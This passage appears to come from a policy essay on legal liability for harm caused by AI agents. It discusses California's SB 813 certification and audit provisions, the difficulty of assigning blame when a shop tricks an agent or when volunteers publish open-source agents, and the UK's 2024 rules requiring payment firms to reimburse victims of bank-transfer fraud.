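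California considered the opposite approach. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have protected companies from civil lawsuits over harm from AI that a private, state-designated body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable and left victims to bear the losses from its mistakes. Under the final law, an audit that followed an identified standard is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This seems a better rule for agents, because a provider can still benefit from a good audit but can't use one to defeat a justified claim.

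Liability would not be simple to apply, because a user might have given vague instructions or a shop might have planted text that tricked the agent. A volunteer who publishes an open-source agent can't refund everyone who runs it, so the law would probably have to treat volunteers differently from companies that sell a service.

Making an intermediary responsible is more useful against scams by people whom the courts can't reach. Since October 2024, UK payment companies have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and the recipient's payment companies split the cost. If the bank's customer lived in Britain and transferred her savings to the scammer's UK account, she would probably get most or all of the money back, whether the message came from a person, a registered agent or an unregistered one. Both companies,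 including the one that let the scammer open an account, would also have a reason to stop the transfer.

Automatic refunds could make some customers less careful. The UK rules deal with this by letting companies deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, with exceptions for vulnerable people.
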